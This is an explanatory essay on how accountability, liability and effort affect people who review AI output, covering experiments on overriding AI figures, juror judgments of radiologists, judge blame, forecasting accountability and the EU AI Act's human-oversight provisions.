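Even having to type a number can discourage people from correcting an AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, so they controlled which were wrong. All participants could mark a figure as incorrect, but some also had to enter the correct one.

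People who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for factors such as age and time spent on the task. The extra work therefore seems to have made people less ready to override the AI without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

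*Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) reports in its abstract that people accepted more wrong suggestions with the extra step, but omits that they also rejected fewer right ones. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the step made people worse reviewers. Whether an organisation should remove such a step depends on which error does it more harm.

Justifying an override usually takes more effort than typing a number, so a rule that requires reasons only for overrides would probably discourage them too. The experiment did not test this, because nobody had to give reasons.

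It did test a financial incentive by offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to their performance. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying hard. Participants corrected 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions to count.

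The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants might have caught some of those errors by reading more carefully. But applying the rules also required a conceptual understanding that many participants probably lacked and that accountability would not have given them.

People with more sceptical attitudes towards AI were more accurate overall. They rejected more correct figures than AI enthusiasts did, but they also caught more wrong ones. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring attitudes when choosing reviewers. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to people more willing to override the AI. With a system that is right 90% of the time, as in the example at the start of this section, the same scepticism could reduce accuracy.

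### The missing comparison and a trial in Bangalore

None of these experiments compared people who knew what their audience thought of the AI with people who did not. This was the main comparison in the 1989 experiment, and it would be easy to repeat with AI advice. Researchers could tell some reviewers that their manager trusts the system, tell others that the manager distrusts it, and tell the rest nothing.

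If the earlier results carry over, reviewers who know the manager's views will conform to them, and reviewers who don't may get better at telling right AI recommendations from wrong ones. To test this, researchers would have to count how many right and how many wrong recommendations each group overrides.

In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) test which part of accountability changes people's behaviour. Their trial at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, registered in March 2026, has two experiments, each with about 400 online participants. In the first, people forecast demand for products with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool are given different information about its reliability and told either that they are responsible for its errors or that a separate analytics team is.

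The second experiment separates three things that workplaces often combine: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. If blame alone changes how much people rely on the AI, an organisation might influence its reviewers without examining their work. If the power to challenge matters most, blaming people who lack it would achieve little.

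The trial's main measure is the weight each participant gives the AI's advice, averaged over all products. This average can hide good judgment, because someone who adopts the good forecasts and ignores the bad ones may have the same average as someone who always moves halfway toward the AI's forecast. But Dharanikota and Ilango will also compare every final forecast with the true demand, so they can see whether accountability makes people more accurate or only changes how much they rely on the AI. In May 2026 the registry still listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date in December 2027 and no results.

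## Whom reviewers of AI answer to, and for what

People who review AI output at work seldom answer to anyone like the researchers and fellow students that participants answered to in most of the experiments. A radiologist, for example, may have to answer to jurors, who know little about radiology and hear about a scan only because a patient came to harm. In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock favoured well-informed audiences that care more about how someone reached a judgment than about any specific outcome, and a malpractice jury may not meet either condition.

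### Jurors and the missed bleed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system. *NEJM AI* published the experiment in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* summarises it. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other over one who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

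The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | about 33% |
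| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. An AI that also made the mistake helped the radiologist's defence a little, but an AI that was right hurt it much more.

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI passes as normal that contain an abnormality. Bernstein says that people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it isn't perfect. A hospital might therefore want jurors to hear about errors so that its radiologists feel free to disagree with the AI. But the results in the third row suggest that disclosing errors also makes it safer to agree with the AI.

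The participants were jurors, so how radiologists would respond is an inference. A radiologist who expects such a jury knows that dismissing a correct flag will look bad. Following a wrong flag usually means an unnecessary test, which is less likely to end in court. The easiest course is to follow the flag, much as people in the 1989 experiment conformed to a partner whose views they knew. Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, sees the same incentive. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients then go through anxiety and follow-up tests.

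Conformity of this kind would make radiologists less willing to override the AI without making them better at telling its correct flags from its incorrect ones. That may be acceptable for brain bleeds, where a miss can be catastrophic. It is harder to defend when the AI raises many false alarms, and jurors who don't know an AI's error rates can't tell whether it does.

### The judge and the drunk driver

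The public doesn't seem to treat every profession this way. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then caused another drunk-driving accident, which killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. More than 2,700 Americans rated how much they blamed the judge.

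Following an algorithm did not shield a judge from blame, and defying it did not attract more blame than following it, though legal scholars had worried about both. Compared with a judge who decided alone, a judge who agreed with the algorithm received more blame, by about 9% of the scale, and one who disagreed received more by about 6%. These two figures did not differ significantly, and advice from the probation officer had similar effects. People did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 new respondents, these small increases were no longer significant.

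Some respondents did react as the scholars had feared. When the judge defied the algorithm, those with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Others seemed to think that judges who agreed with the algorithm had given up their duty to decide. "They hold the office," one wrote. Ozer and colleagues caution that their statistical evidence for this second reaction is not very robust.

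The radiologist may have fared differently for several reasons, though neither experiment tested them. The bleed was already on the scan, and the AI's flag showed that it could be found, whereas nobody could be sure that the defendant would drink and drive again. People may also expect a judge to use discretion. The questions also differed, since Bernstein's participants decided yes or no on liability, while the others rated blame on a scale.

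However, reviewers act on how they expect their audience to react, and they may be wrong. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to contradict an AI's warning that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. The public would in fact have blamed the judge just as much whether or not the judge followed the algorithm, but that matters little if such beliefs drive decisions.

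### Answering for the method or the result

An employer has more choice than a court about what to hold reviewers accountable for. It can judge them on how they reached their decisions (process accountability) or on how the decisions turned out (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each in their advice to American intelligence agencies.

Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to punish people for events outside their control. Analysts who fear such punishment may agree with the consensus because they believe they can't all be fired. Someone reviewing an AI's output can protect themselves in a similar way by following its recommendation.

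People can also manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received. This made their earnings grow steadily but harmed the company as a whole. Analysts could similarly improve their accuracy by taking on easier questions.

Results can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. If a warning is right and someone acts on it, the predicted event may never happen, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A reviewer who upholds an AI's warning about a child at risk would face this problem whenever social workers prevented the harm.

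Those who prefer outcome accountability reply that process checks turn into empty rituals. People focus on convincing their superiors that they are rigorous, and a reviewer can fill in every box on a form without thinking about the case. Judging people by their results can also vindicate someone who was right against the prevailing view, and it leaves people free to find better methods than the official ones.

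Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the comparison was fair. Researchers usually left process-accountable participants to guess what a good procedure was, so these participants could not simply comply with one. Researchers also tended to offer them an interview, a sign of respect, while participants who answered for outcomes sometimes got only a bonus. Most organisations tell their staff what the procedure is, and staff can conform to it even if it is bad. Process accountability at work may therefore lose much of the benefit it had in the laboratory.

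### Ten months of forecasting

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for process over ten months in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could change their forecasts at any time. All participants received the same 90 minutes of training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams.

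Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance, and so a 25% chance of not occurring, and it occurs, they score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast.

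| Accountable for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups was wider on later questions in the tournament. Hour-long laboratory studies would miss such an effect.

For individual forecasters, though, the gap was only about 0.018, and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. Most of the advantage appeared only after the researchers averaged many people's forecasts, which is little help to a reviewer who decides alone. The accuracy group also received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned the outcomes but got no detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the end of the season. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from feedback, which an organisation can give its reviewers without threatening them.

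In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored much worse (0.411) than people who answered for accuracy (0.282). This evidence is weaker because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, they did not randomly assign people to the group without accountability. That group also received no training or feedback. Training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since untrained forecasters who answered for accuracy did about as well as trained ones.

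Process accountability made people's reasoning more useful to others. Forecasters changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time after reading a justification from the process group, compared with 8.2% after reading one from the accuracy group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes improved the forecast. Reviewers' written reasons might likewise help their colleagues learn where an AI system fails, even if writing them doesn't make the reviewers more accurate.

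Outcome accountability requires someone to find out the outcome, but in many reviewing jobs people discover only some of the mistakes. A lender that turns down an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether release would have been safe. Reviewers who answered for results in these jobs would have good reason to refuse loans and jail people. The tournament also scored people on many questions, which reduces the effect of luck, whereas a jury judges a single scan.

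### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Jurors can still take process into account, as Bernstein and his colleagues showed in a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly overrode it. For some participants, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. For the others, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

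According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, but only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so when the radiologist did two. The 52.9% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI. The study can't show whether jurors were swayed by the second reading or by the independence of the first, because the two versions differed in both.

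Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result might also make radiologists more accurate, although a study of jurors can't test this. Reading first forces them to examine the scan themselves, and failing to look was the main cause of commission errors in Skitka's flight simulation. If the hospital records the first reading, it can later check whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed.

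But recording a reading also gives the radiologist a position to defend, and the 1989 experiment suggests that this could lead to defensive bolstering. A radiologist who has written "no bleed" may treat the AI's flag as an objection to answer, and changing the reading leaves a record of the first mistake. The radiologist in the story looked again and still kept the wrong answer. Jurors took the second look as a sign of care, but it could equally have been bolstering.

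The 1989 result may not fully apply to radiologists. The participants knew that a partner would see the political positions they had marked, and they then received no new evidence, whereas an AI's flag gives a radiologist a specific reason to look again. A hospital could reduce the pressure by keeping first readings private, but a private reading is no use as a defence in court. It could instead ask a second radiologist to settle disagreements, so that nobody has to judge their own first reading.

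Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning radiologists to read scans before or after seeing the AI's results, with or without a record of the first reading. They would need to count both the correct AI flags that radiologists dismiss and the wrong ones they follow.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the organisations around the reviewer. Article 14 requires the providers that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions, and remain aware of automation bias.

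Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority" and to support them (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). These provisions place no duty on the reviewer personally. They also do not specify whom the reviewer should answer to, whether the reviewer should answer for process or outcome, or whether the reviewer should know this beforehand. The 1999 review suggests that all of these affect how carefully people think.

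The duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI built into regulated products. These dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

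Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, while the deployer controls many of its causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases reviewers handle, what training they get, and whether they answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to deal with automation bias too.

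They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty just by putting a notice in the manual. Some evidence supports this worry, since Kupfer and colleagues' warning did not improve recruiters' choices and Skitka's training helped only partly.

The Act does not mention the opposite mistake, under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this may encourage providers to design systems that users override too often. The resulting errors would harm deployers and the people whose cases the reviewers got wrong.

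Another gap is that a provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk, even in a listed area, if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. It might do so, for example, because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this decision before the system goes on the market. Article 14 then does not apply to the system, even though people may over-rely on a system that is only supposed to support them.

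Enforcement would also be difficult, because a single bad decision can't establish automation bias. Courts would probably have to rely on experts, who could, for instance, check time stamps for signs that reviewers had not been paying attention. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, it breaks that promise, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law would not necessarily use the provider's threshold.

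### Why agreement with the AI proves little

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, followed a 2025 brief on human oversight with a checklist. In the checklist, the EDPS (2026) says that effective oversight depends heavily on its design, that riskier uses need more formal and robust checks, and that organisations should always document these checks. Organisations can easily document how often reviewers agree with the system, but a very high rate can't by itself show that reviewers approve everything without thinking.

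Suppose again that a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. A perfect reviewer overrides the ten wrong ones, so she agrees with the system 90% of the time and gets every case right. A careless reviewer who overrides ten at random also agrees 90% of the time, but on average he corrects one mistake and introduces nine, which leaves 82 correct decisions. If the system were right 99% of the time, the perfect reviewer would agree with it 99% of the time, almost as often as someone who approved every recommendation without opening a file.

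The Kentucky bail study estimates how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions, which an agreement rate can't show. But it doesn't show whether the changed decisions were better. To find out, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. It could have independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, or add test cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal work. In a live system, someone would have to catch those test cases before they affected anybody. Reviewers should also know about these checks in advance, so that they make each decision expecting to answer for it.
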